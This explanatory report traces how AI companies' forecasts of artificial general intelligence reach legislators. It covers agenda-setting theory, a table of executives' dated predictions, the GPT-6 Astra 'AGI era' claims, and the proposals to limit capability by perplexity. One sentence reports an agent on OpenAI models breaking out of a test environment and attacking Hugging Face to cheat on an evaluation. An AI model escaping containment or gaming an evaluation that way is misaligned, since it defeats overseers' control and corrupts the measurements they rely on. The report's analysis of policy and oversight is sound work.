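# How AI companies' forecasts of artificial general intelligence reach legislators and the public

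## The companies, the officials and what would count as influence

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, testified to the US Senate's commerce committee on May 8, 2025. He told the senators that his company was "now confident" of reaching artificial general intelligence before Donald Trump's term ends in January 2029 (Altman 2025, *Testimony of Sam Altman*).

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Several of the companies that build the most capable general models, known as frontier labs, have made it their goal. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind. Their leaders have forecast AGI's arrival for years in interviews, essays and hearings, and some of them now expect it much sooner than they once did. According to Sam Altman of OpenAI, his co-founder Greg Brockman told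 senators in 2016 that AGI was probably 10 to 100 years off. Legislators now repeat such forecasts, dispute them and write them into bills. It is harder to establish whether the forecasts change what legislators do.

### What the forecasts are about

A timeline is a forecast of when a stated level of AI will exist. It may be a date, a range like Brockman's, or a probability. OpenAI uses a probability in its charter, where it promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to AGI first. It gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

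The meaning of a forecast then depends on the level of capability it refers to. In the same charter OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the term "powerful AI", and in *The Adolescence of Technology* he lists several properties of such a model, the first being that it is "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields". He pictures the result as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". If both companies forecast 2027, they could be predicting different systems. A system that did the ordinary work of accountants, programmers and call center staff better than they do, without supervision, might meet OpenAI's definition without ever having an idea worth a Nobel Prize. A model that was smarter than Nobel Prize winners at biology and mathematics would have Amodei's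 first property even if most paid work, much of it physical, went on as before. A senator worried about unemployment should care more about OpenAI's forecast, and one worried about engineered pathogens should care more about Anthropic's.

OpenAI's own wording has varied too. Its older page *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Before the Senate, Altman called AGI "a weakly defined term" and offered what looks like a lower bar, a system that handles increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields". *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) restates the company's mission to make AGI benefit everyone but doesn't define the term. Anyone who combines the charter's definition with the date given in the testimony gets a forecast that Altman did not quite make. Companies also have reason to care about the wording. *Washington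 is waking up to AGI*, a June 2025 issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reported that contract talks between OpenAI and Microsoft had run into difficulty over what AGI means.

Legislators also use their own definitions of AGI. At a hearing that month, transcribed in the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), the Illinois Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* and defined AGI as AI that "meets or exceeds human capabilities and can take action without human intervention". The second half of his definition concerns control more than ability, and Altman's Senate wording includes nothing like it.

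Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, though some bills define it loosely enough to include AGI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order of September 29 that replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the executive branch. According to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), the order uses the existing statutory definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals people set, and so would include a spam filter. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, expects Congress to ignore the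 new usage and keep the term for models at or near "the high bar of super intelligence". Because the administration's two-word term sounds the same as the industry's "superintelligence", a count of officials who mentioned superintelligence after September 2026 will include people talking about ordinary software.

### How a problem reaches a legislature

Officials have time for only a few of the many problems they could attend to. The political scientist John Kingdon called these few the agenda, which he defined as the subjects to which officials are "paying some serious attention at any given time" (quoted in Maricopa Community Colleges' college textbook *Agendas and Agenda Setting*). A policy agenda in this sense is distinct from the laws that result.

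Kingdon's 1984 account of how issues reach the policy agenda is still the usual starting point. He saw three streams of activity that run at the same time and mostly separately. In the first, people come to see a situation as a problem that government should deal with, perhaps after an accident. In the second, specialists develop proposals. The third is politics, including elections, lobbying and shifts in the public mood. As *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) explains the theory, an issue reaches the agenda when the streams meet during a brief "policy window", and a persistent advocate, or "policy entrepreneur", often helps bring them together.

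Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, stress that attention shifts quickly between issues while workable proposals take a long time to develop, so advocates prepare a proposal first and then wait for a problem to attach it to. Sustained attention to a problem may come only once officials know that a solution exists.

A timeline belongs to the problem stream. It gives a distant possibility a deadline, and so gives legislators a reason to take it up in the current session. Amodei thinks legislatures badly need to move faster, and in a 2026 essay he compared politics in the face of AI to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who takes a full day to say hello. The same deadline can accompany very different proposals. Altman followed his forecast with a case for more chips, energy and data centers. Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, told the House hearing that powerful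 AI could be buildable by early 2027, in *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), and asked for chip export controls and federal testing. Senator Bernie Sanders, responding to the same prospect, wants Congress to ban superintelligence.

Khanal and colleagues, whose work Signé summarizes, think large technology companies are more than ordinary advocates. They call them "super policy entrepreneurs" because they operate in all three streams of policymaking: they direct attention to some problems over others, present their own platforms as the solution, and lobby. Signé also describes a study by Schiff that complicates this view. Schiff found that public attention to AI on social media led congressional attention, but only when the public was discussing economic effects and not when it was discussing ethics.

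An issue can reach the agenda without becoming law. Later researchers added a second window for the decision itself, where vetoes and the number of seats each party holds matter more than alarm. The theory is also loose, and DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, acknowledge the criticism that researchers use Kingdon's vocabulary without agreeing on what its terms mean. His scheme is a decent guide to where influence might occur, but it cannot establish that influence did occur in a particular case.

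In the US Congress, much of this activity takes place in committees, which are groups of members who specialize in a subject and usually consider bills on it first. The chair largely decides how the committee spends its time. At a hearing, the committee takes evidence from witnesses. The June 2025 hearing followed the standard order. The chair and the ranking member (the senior member from the other party) made opening statements, three witnesses made theirs, and then members asked questions. Members can also send questions afterwards. Clark submitted his answers, *Questions for the Record* (2025), eleven weeks later.

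Staff do much of the work that the public does not see, such as finding witnesses, briefing the member, preparing questions and helping to draft bills. Kingdon placed them among the people who test and soften proposals long before a vote. Many bills open with a findings clause, in which the sponsors state the facts and opinions they think justify the bill. The clause imposes no duties, and it is an obvious place to quote a chief executive.

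### The routes a statement can take

Companies reach officials directly through testimony, written submissions and private meetings. Transformer reported, from newly released documents, that Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, had met Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind.

An official without that kind of access will more likely get the statement from an intermediary, such as a journalist, an outside witness or a campaign group. Press coverage matters because, according to the theory summarized in Montgomery College's *Agenda Setting Theory*, it affects which problems governments notice. It can also alter the claim. In his 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be one to two years away and added in the same sentence that "it could also be considerably further out". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) attributed to him a "strong belief that within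 a year or two" the country of geniuses would be a reality. The same article quotes another of his hedges, that continued exponential progress "is not certain", but a busy staff member would probably still remember the date rather than the hedge. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'Country of geniuses in a data center'*, presented the essay as an appeal to US policymakers to wake up, so the press reported whom the essay was meant for as well as what it said.

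Companies can use both testimony and press interviews on the same day. Hours before Clark testified, Semafor published *Beating China in AI is half the battle* (2025), an interview with him about what he would tell the committee.

Outside witnesses can bring company forecasts into hearings even if no company is present. In *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary*, a witness from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) quoted Amodei, Altman and Hassabis by name on when AGI would arrive. But at the June 2025 hearing, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, spoke of a "San Francisco consensus" that very advanced capabilities might arrive "sooner than anyone is prepared for", without attributing it to any company.

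Former insiders have an advantage over serving executives in persuading legislators. According to an opinion piece in TIME, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, appeared at a Senate hearing in September 2024. Senator Josh Hawley remarked that such witnesses lacked the "vested interest in painting that rosy picture" that executives have. He might therefore give more weight to a forecast from someone who had resigned than to the same forecast from a chief executive.

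Speakers at a hearing can also repeat each other's remarks. In June 2025 Krishnamoorthi, the ranking member, displayed a poster with words that the press had attributed to OpenAI's chief scientist, about wanting to "build a bunker before we release AGI". Shortly afterwards Beall, crediting Krishnamoorthi, told the committee that the architects of these systems "are purchasing remote bunkers". Beall's version changed a wish to build a bunker into a claim that bunkers were being bought, and treating the two mentions as separate evidence would count one remark twice.

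### Hearing, repeating, believing, acting

A legislator may hear a company's claim, repeat it, believe it or act on it. These are easily confused, but each takes different evidence to show.

Showing that a legislator even heard a claim is harder than it looks. The transcript lists sixteen members as present in June 2025, but members come and go, so the list doesn't show who was in the room for a given sentence. A log of a minister's meetings shows whom the minister met, but usually little about what was said. Official records also contain documents that may never have been read aloud. For example, the U.S. House of Representatives' printed record of a hearing by the same judiciary subcommittee includes a White House report on AI talent that one member had submitted. The best evidence that a legislator heard a claim is a question or reply in which the legislator refers to it.

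Uptake is the visible trace left when someone repeats a claim, whether as a quotation, a paraphrase or a citation. It can be hard to tell whose claim was repeated. At the 2024 hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal said of AGI that "one to three years has been the latest prediction". He was clearly passing on somebody's timeline, but he didn't name the source in that remark. It may not have been a company, since Saunders, who was not speaking for one, was among those who thought three years possible. A name would identify the source, and a phrase as distinctive as "country of geniuses" would be almost enough to do so.

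Belief is the hardest of the four to establish, because officials' public statements serve public purposes and may not reflect what they think. Better evidence would be an official giving the same estimate in private, in an anonymous survey, or to an audience that did not want to hear it. Representative Dusty Johnson said at the June 2025 hearing that he suspected its testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". He was guessing about his colleagues, and his remark concerns the danger of AI more than when AGI might arrive.

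A member's actions, such as introducing a bill, voting or moving money, are easy to observe, but it is harder to show what caused them. Influence is a change in what officials attend to or do that would not have happened without a particular statement. Showing it requires knowing the order of events, and preferably having drafts and correspondence, or a comparison with similar officials whom the statement never reached. Sometimes the order of events is enough to rule a cause out. Krishnamoorthi announced in his opening remarks, before any witness had spoken, that he was working on an AGI Safety Act, so the oral testimony that morning cannot have given him the idea. Something a company leader said earlier may have given it to him.

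A quotation in a bill therefore proves only that someone repeated the forecast. A staff member may have found it, and the sponsor may never have seen the original. The sponsor need not believe it either, since a critic of the companies can use their predictions against them while privately dismissing those predictions as sales talk. Introducing a bill is an act, but the forecast may not have prompted it, because the quotation may have been added last. If Kingdon is right that advocates start with finished proposals and then look for problems to attach them to, we should expect that some sponsors chose the remedy before a forecast was added to the bill. An early draft without the quotation would suggest this order, while evidence that the sponsor had other plans until the forecast reached the office would suggest influence.

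A search of speeches and bills can also miss influence, because a minister whom a chief executive persuaded in a private meeting may never quote the conversation.

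## What the companies have said about when AGI will arrive

To trace a forecast into a speech or a bill, a researcher first needs to know who made it, when, what level of AI it referred to and how it was hedged. The leaders of the frontier labs have made many forecasts. In 2023 they mostly gave loose ranges, somewhere between two and ten years, and were referring to different systems. By September 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thought that AGI had arrived, and before the end of November he and Altman were asking other labs to agree on limits to superintelligence.

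### The dated forecasts

The table lists the main public forecasts from six companies, leaving out testimony.

| Date | Speaker | Where | What would arrive | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI | Company blog | AI above expert level in most fields | Conceivably within ten years |
| May 2023 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Newspaper conference | Human-level AI | A few years, maybe within a decade |
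| July 2023 | Elon Musk, xAI | Live audio on Twitter | Superintelligence | Five or six years |
| Aug 2023 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Podcast | AI that passes for a well-educated person in an hour's talk | Possibly two or three years |
| Apr 2024 | Musk | Interview with the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund | AI smarter than the smartest person | Probably 2025, within two years |
| Sept 2024 | Altman | Personal essay | Superintelligence | Possibly "a few thousand days" |
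| Oct 2024 | Amodei | Personal essay | Powerful AI | As early as 2026, or much later |
| Dec 2024 | Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | Podcast | AGI | Plausibly five to seven years, up to ten |
| Jan 2025 | Altman | Magazine interview | AGI | Probably before January 2029 |
| Mar 2025 | Anthropic | Submission to the White House | Powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Mar 2025 | Hassabis | Press briefing | Progress towards AGI | Over five to ten years |
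| July 2025 | Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Open letter | Superintelligence | "Now in sight", no date |
| Sept 2025 | Altman | Newspaper interview | AI that does things people cannot | By 2030 |
| Jan 2026 | Musk | Davos | AI smarter than any person | End of 2026, or 2027 |
| Jan 2026 | Hassabis | Davos | AI with all human cognitive abilities | 50% chance by 2030 |
| Jan 2026 | Amodei | Personal essay | Powerful AI | Possibly one to two years, or considerably longer |
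| Feb 2026 | Suleyman | Newspaper interview | Automation of most professional computer work | 12 to 18 months |
| Feb 2026 | Altman | Summit in New Delhi | Early superintelligence | Perhaps a couple of years |
| July 2026 | Altman | Investors' podcast | AGI | "Very close" |
| Sept 2026 | Brockman | Press briefing | AGI | Already here, in his opinion |

Amodei's date has moved little since October 2024, when his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* said powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 but could also take much longer. At Davos in January 2025, he told the Wall Street Journal that he didn't know whether AI would be better than almost all people at almost everything by 2027, and that it could plausibly take longer, though probably not much longer. Three weeks later, in a statement on the Paris AI summit, he wrote that the "country of geniuses" was possible by 2026 or 2027 and would almost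 certainly come by 2030. Reporters tended to keep the early date. In a comparison of several executives that September, Fortune (2025) said he believed AI would beat humans "in almost everything" by 2027.

Hassabis gives a longer range, partly because his definition of AGI is more demanding. He means a machine with all the cognitive abilities that people have, including scientific originality. He has suggested testing for this by training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein had by 1915. A model could do most office work and still fail this test. At the March 2025 briefing, he said he expected many of the missing abilities to emerge over the next five to ten years, as the field started to move towards AGI. CNBC made a firmer claim in its headline, that human-level AI would arrive within that time. His 50% chance of AGI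 by 2030 is the only numerical probability in the table, and it leaves an equal chance that AGI arrives later or never.

Musk has repeatedly predicted that AI smarter than the smartest person is about a year away. In April 2024 he expected it in 2025. By September 2025, according to Fortune, he expected it "by next year", and in January 2026 he gave the date as the end of that year or the next. Zuckerberg has given hardly any dates. When he announced in January 2024 that Meta was trying to build general intelligence, he didn't say when it would succeed.

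Altman began without a date too. His February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* said AGI could come soon or far in the future. His September 2024 forecast of superintelligence in a "few thousand days" is less exact than it sounds, since two thousand days from then is early 2030 and three thousand is late 2032. In Bloomberg's *Sam Altman on ChatGPT’s First Two Years* (2025), he said AGI would probably come during Trump's term, and he repeated that forecast to the Senate four months later. In February 2026 he told the New Delhi summit that, "if we are right", early versions of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away. His date for superintelligence had moved from the early 2030s to about 2028 in seventeen months.

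### From AGI to superintelligence

In January 2025 Altman wrote in another essay, *Reflections*, that OpenAI knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" and was beginning to aim for superintelligence. Within two weeks a rumor had spread on X that the company had already built AGI in secret. Fortune (2025) reported on January 20 that Altman had replied, "We are not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it", and had told followers to cut their expectations "by 100x". The two statements are compatible, since OpenAI could know how to build AGI without having built it, but a reader who saw only the essay would have thought the company was much closer to AGI than a reader who saw only the reply.

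Sam Altman's June 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, was mostly about what comes after AGI. It gave dates for particular steps, such as robots that might do real-world tasks by 2027, and described current AI as a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", according to AI News. Recursive self-improvement means AI helping to build better AI, which then helps to build still better AI. The Washington Times (2025) quoted his remark that ChatGPT was "already more powerful than any human who has ever lived" in some respects. The qualifier is important because even a search engine exceeds human abilities in some respects.

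Meta made the same move that month. It invested about $15 billion in the data company Scale AI and put Scale's chief executive in charge of a new superintelligence lab. The lab's name did not commit Meta to a date for reaching superintelligence. In *Narrative power in the AI era*, the venture capital firm Foundation Capital read the name as a way to justify Meta's spending on AI and to recruit, since top researchers would rather join a superintelligence lab than work on advertising. The firm has its own interest in how companies tell their stories, but its reading is plausible.

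By August 2025 several people who had promoted AGI were backing away from the word. Fortune (2025) described a "vibe shift" that month. Altman had called AGI "not a super-useful term" on CNBC. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, had said in April that he expected AGI within three to five years, but was now urging Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, called AGI "overhyped".

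Altman then proposed retiring the term. On the Big Technology Podcast in December 2025 he conceded, as Windows Central reported, that "we never defined that", and suggested that AGI might already have arrived. He wanted people to define superintelligence properly instead, and suggested defining it as a system that could do better than any person, even one using AI, as president, head of a large company or director of a major laboratory. OpenAI's April 2026 policy report used a similar standard, which Tiwari (2026), in *Superintelligence AI can outperform smartest humans using AI*, summarized as AI that outperforms the smartest humans even when AI assists them.

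That standard is demanding, and arguably clearer than any of OpenAI's definitions of AGI. It also gets harder to meet as AI improves, because a person with a 2026 model is a much stronger competitor than a person with a 2023 model. A system could fail even if it were better than one that passed the year before.

The meaning of AGI has shifted outside OpenAI too. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a September 2026 article in Scientific American, Musser traces the term to a small group of researchers who wanted to build thinking machines when most of the field had given up on the idea. They expected AGI first and superintelligence later. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, told Musser that many people who now say AGI mean superintelligence. He distinguishes how general a system is from how capable it is. In his view, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while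 the first large language models were general even though they could barely write. By that standard, AGI arrived years ago, as he and Peter Norvig argued in a 2023 essay. Joscha Bach, an AI researcher who worked on AGI early on, disagrees. He thinks a truly intelligent system should be able to learn from far less data than current models need.

A forecast with a later date may be for more capable AI. In January 2025, Altman forecast AGI by January 2029. His September 2025 forecast for 2030 doesn't conflict with this, because it concerned AI that can do things people cannot. A headline that uses "AGI" for both will make him seem to have become more cautious.

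### Dates for jobs and discoveries

As the word AGI lost favor, executives began to predict when AI would have particular effects. Altman wrote in *Reflections* that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025. In May 2025, Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Suleyman went further in February 2026, telling the Financial Times that within 12 to 18 months AI would fully automate most of the tasks of lawyers, accountants, project managers and other people who work at a computer.

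These forecasts are easier to understand than forecasts of AGI, and governments already measure employment, unlike AGI. But they conflate AI becoming able to do a task with people losing their jobs. Suleyman was forecasting the first. Whether an accountant loses her job also depends on what her employer buys, what clients will accept, who is liable for mistakes, and how much more accounting people want once it is cheap. His forecast could come true in full without the number of accountants changing much for some years.

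OpenAI has also given dates for when AI could do scientific work. In October 2025 Altman set the company two goals, an AI research assistant at the level of an intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, and added that the company might fail to meet them. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), published a week later, opens by saying that the Turing test, long a symbol of machine intelligence, went "whooshing by" while daily life carried on. Business Today's *‘We’ve crossed a major threshold’* (2025) reported two forecasts from the statement, that AI would make small discoveries by 2026 and major ones by 2028. Outsiders could check such forecasts without settling what AGI is, although people would still argue over what counts as a major discovery and how much of it the AI did.

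### GPT-6 Astra and the claim that AGI is here

In 2026 OpenAI's leaders went from forecasting dates for AGI to saying it had been built or nearly built, then partly retracted the claim. Altman told Forbes, for a profile published early in the year, that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it." A few days later he said he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", and that AGI still needed "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs", according to techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*, a repost of an item in The Verge.

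In July he said on the Relentless podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." The singularity is a supposed point at which AI begins to improve faster than people can follow. Fortune (2026) reported the remark alongside an incident from the previous week, in which an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Musk also wrote on X that "We are in the Singularity," but neither man gave a way to test the claim.

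OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. In *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, Fried (2026) reported for Axios on the press briefing, where Brockman personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He told reporters, "I think it might be about this model," and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era." NDTV, citing The Verge, quoted him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

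When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman avoided saying yes. He had already admitted that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing" and no longer a trigger in a contract, and he now called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". This was the second time in a year that one of OpenAI's founders had used the word "spiritual" when asked how literally to take a claim about AGI. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes Brockman's answers from The New Stack and concludes that he was using AGI as a marketing term.

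OpenAI's contract with Microsoft affects how much weight the claim deserves. Under earlier agreements, Microsoft, which had invested at least $13 billion in OpenAI, would have lost commercial access to its technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Declaring AGI could therefore have cost Microsoft a great deal and would probably have led to a court case. The commentator enlightenedspectator, who has collected OpenAI's changing definitions, notes a report in The Information that one of these agreements defined AGI as a system capable of generating $100 billion in profits. By September 2026, the clause no longer applied and declaring AGI had no financial cost.

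OpenAI also rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity under its own safety framework, meaning the model could potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. According to Fried, OpenAI slowed the release to do more safety testing once it saw that Astra might reach this threshold, and it limited the strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. Brockman's opinion about AGI made the headlines but did not affect the release, unlike the cybersecurity rating, which had a written definition.

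Journalists disagreed about whether the claim was Brockman's or OpenAI's. Horne (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI wasn't officially calling the model AGI and that Brockman was speaking for himself. Franzen (2026) wrote in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that the company considered Astra the likely onset of AGI, and quoted the charter's definition, which requires a system to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Brockman doesn't seem to have claimed that much. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model the most intelligent and best aligned in the world, which compares it with other models rather than with people.

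Three days after the launch, 钛媒体's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI*, a long article on a Chinese technology site, reported that OpenAI executives considered AGI 80% complete and expected an internal AGI system by the end of 2026. That is hard to reconcile with "we're there" unless the executives were using different definitions, which is quite likely given the company's record. That week, a legislator looking for OpenAI's position on AGI could have quoted a respectable source for any of three answers: it had arrived, it was four months away, or the term didn't mean much.

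### How the audience shapes the claim

Altman told Bloomberg that in OpenAI's early recruiting, "the pitch was just come build AGI." He said the idea was then close to heresy, so it put off 99% of people but attracted the original thinkers he wanted. Recruiting this way required a bold goal but no date for reaching it.

On Meta's earnings call in October 2025, Zuckerberg told investors that some people expected superintelligence in a few years while others thought it would take five, seven or more. He said Meta should build computing capacity early to be ready for the most optimistic case. If superintelligence came later, he argued, the company could use the extra capacity in its main business or slow its building for a while. Three months earlier, he had written in an open letter to the public that superintelligence was "in sight", without mentioning this range of opinion. Acknowledging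 the uncertainty on the call let him defend the spending without promising shareholders a date.

Altman made a comparable argument in July 2026 on *Invest Like the Best*, a podcast for investors. *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, 龙's Chinese account of the interview, reports that he thought AGI was "very close" and that GPT-5.6, OpenAI's model at the time, was near the threshold. He also argued that moderate profits on trillions of dollars of revenue would pay for training large models. That month he told another podcast's audience that the singularity had begun, but to investors he described AGI as still slightly in the future, which meant it could still be a reason to buy computing power.

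In early 2025 Anthropic published a forecast for the public and another for the government within a month, and the second was more definite. In February, Amodei's statement on the Paris summit said powerful AI would arrive "possibly" by 2026 or 2027, with 2030 as the outer limit. On March 6 Anthropic published its recommendations to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was collecting advice for a national AI plan. Anthropic wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", and credited the forecast to *Machines of Loving Grace*. That essay had said only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. The submission presented this early possibility as the expected date and gave no outer limit. It also asked for government testing of models, tighter export controls on chips and a large increase in electricity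 supply, all of which are more urgent if powerful AI is two years away.

The reason for the difference is uncertain. Whoever drafted the submission may have been compressing a long essay, or by March Anthropic's leaders may have expected powerful AI by early 2027. Either way, an official who relied on the submission would have misstated Amodei's essay while quoting Anthropic accurately.

OpenAI's statements between May and August 2025 vary in a different way. Altman gave the Senate a date for AGI in May. In his June essay for general readers, he listed a sequence of milestones and wrote that superintelligence was near. In August, on CNBC, whose viewers include many investors, he questioned whether AGI was a useful term. These differences don't necessarily mean that he tailored his message to each audience, since he had also told the senators that AGI was "weakly defined". The questions also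 differed. CNBC was asking about GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that week and which many users found disappointing. Because GPT-5 fell short of AGI, Altman had an obvious reason to discuss definitions.

Altman has used these terms even more loosely with readers who follow the business closely. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, from October 2025, when asked for the idea behind OpenAI's many deals, he answered that the company was trying to build "very capable AI, AGI, superintelligence", as if the choice of word made little difference. It may not have mattered to people deciding whether to work with OpenAI, but a legislator drafting a definition has to choose one term.

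### From forecasts to limits

In September 2026, the month of the Astra release, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic discussed how fast AI should advance as well as how fast it would. Amodei published the essay *We must pace the frontier*. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman argued that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast his company moves. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed measuring how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents' actions, and how a lab divides its computing power. It planned to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data so they could monitor such figures.

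In an October 29 talk with the Stripe co-founder John Collison, published as *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), Altman treated superhuman models as a present problem. He considered the problem of keeping such models inside a closed test environment unsolved.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the first concrete proposal in November. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported that Pachocki wanted the whole industry to adopt limits with perplexity as a shared measure. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), which it learns to do from a vast amount of text during pretraining, the first stage of training. If the model gives the correct next token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. Researchers average the loss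 over a long test text, and perplexity is *e* raised to that average. A model that gave the correct token a probability of one in eight every time would have a loss of about 2.08 and a perplexity of 8, as if it were always choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity for every lab's models. Labs divide text into tokens differently, and would have to agree on a test text and a unit before they could compare their numbers.

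Under Pachocki's plan, each lab would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a stated milestone. On November 30, Altman and Brockman made the political case in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to keep building smarter AI while limiting "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Faisal (2026) gives more of their reasoning in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. People might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI, one that wants what they want it to want, if it were far beyond their understanding. The limits could therefore loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman would go without superintelligence if the only way to get it were to give up human control of the future, and they think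 every frontier lab should be willing to commit to the same.

Perplexity is an imperfect measure for this aim. Constantin's (2026) headline, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes a limit relative to people, but perplexity doesn't compare AI with people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people are worse than even fairly small language models at predicting the next token. AI therefore passed the human level on this measure years ago, when nobody thought it was smarter than people in general, so somebody would have to decide by other means which perplexity is too low.

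Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve in return for OpenAI's, though labs rarely release such curves, and offered to work on shared measures. He agreed that labs must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. He considers loss an excellent research tool but thinks a complete scheme for pacing AI would have to make up for its drawbacks as a limit. He notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. So it seems that a lab at the limit could keep improving its models in that stage without any change in their measured loss.

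Neither OpenAI's proposal nor Kaplan's reply depends on a date for AGI. A limit on perplexity would apply whenever a model reached it, whether in 2027 or 2035, and a regulator could check it without deciding whether the model was generally intelligent. The two companies are also asking competitors to accept the same restraint, so both have a commercial interest in how those competitors respond.

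## Hearings and private briefings in the US Congress

When company leaders give Congress a forecast, they usually also ask for something, and the request may not follow closely from the forecast. Between May 2023 and May 2025, Altman's forecast of AGI became much firmer, yet he wanted much lighter regulation.

### Altman's two hearings

On May 16, 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Altman testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. He told the senators that AGI might take a long time, but that he wasn't sure. He also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to in the next six months. An open letter that spring had asked all labs to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, so OpenAI was roughly doing what the letter asked, though it had not agreed to it.

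His main request was for a licensing agency. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* quotes him as wanting a body that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away. According to The Washington Times (2023), he suggested combining licensing and testing requirements for developing as well as releasing powerful models. The need for a license would have depended on a model's capabilities, so the proposal did not rely on a forecast of when AGI would arrive.

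The senators' own reason for urgency was regret about social media. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the printed record of the hearing, begins with Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, playing a clone of his voice reading remarks written by ChatGPT. He then said that Congress had failed to act on social media in time and had to act on AI before the risks became real. His biggest fear was the loss of millions of jobs. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, wondered whether AI would turn out more like the printing press or the atom bomb. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said the Senate's founders had designed it to slow things down. None of the three mentioned AGI or gave a date in his opening remarks.

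Blumenthal said Altman had been constructive in drawing attention to AI's pitfalls and promise, and that this was "the reason why we wanted you to be here today". Committee chairs rarely say in public that an executive's statements led to an invitation. But Blumenthal was referring to statements about danger, and he quoted Altman's word "scary" rather than any timeline. Afterwards he told reporters that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs". Fortune (2023) reported no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping new rules.

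Two years later Altman appeared before the Senate's commerce committee, whose chair, Ted Cruz, had called the hearing "Winning the AI Race". Altman's written testimony included the forecast of AGI before January 2029 and a schedule for the years in between, with AI agents doing sophisticated software engineering in 2025, a possible wave of scientific breakthroughs in 2026, and robots handling routine physical tasks in 2027. He followed this with a request for more infrastructure: "Infrastructure is destiny, and we need a lot more of it."

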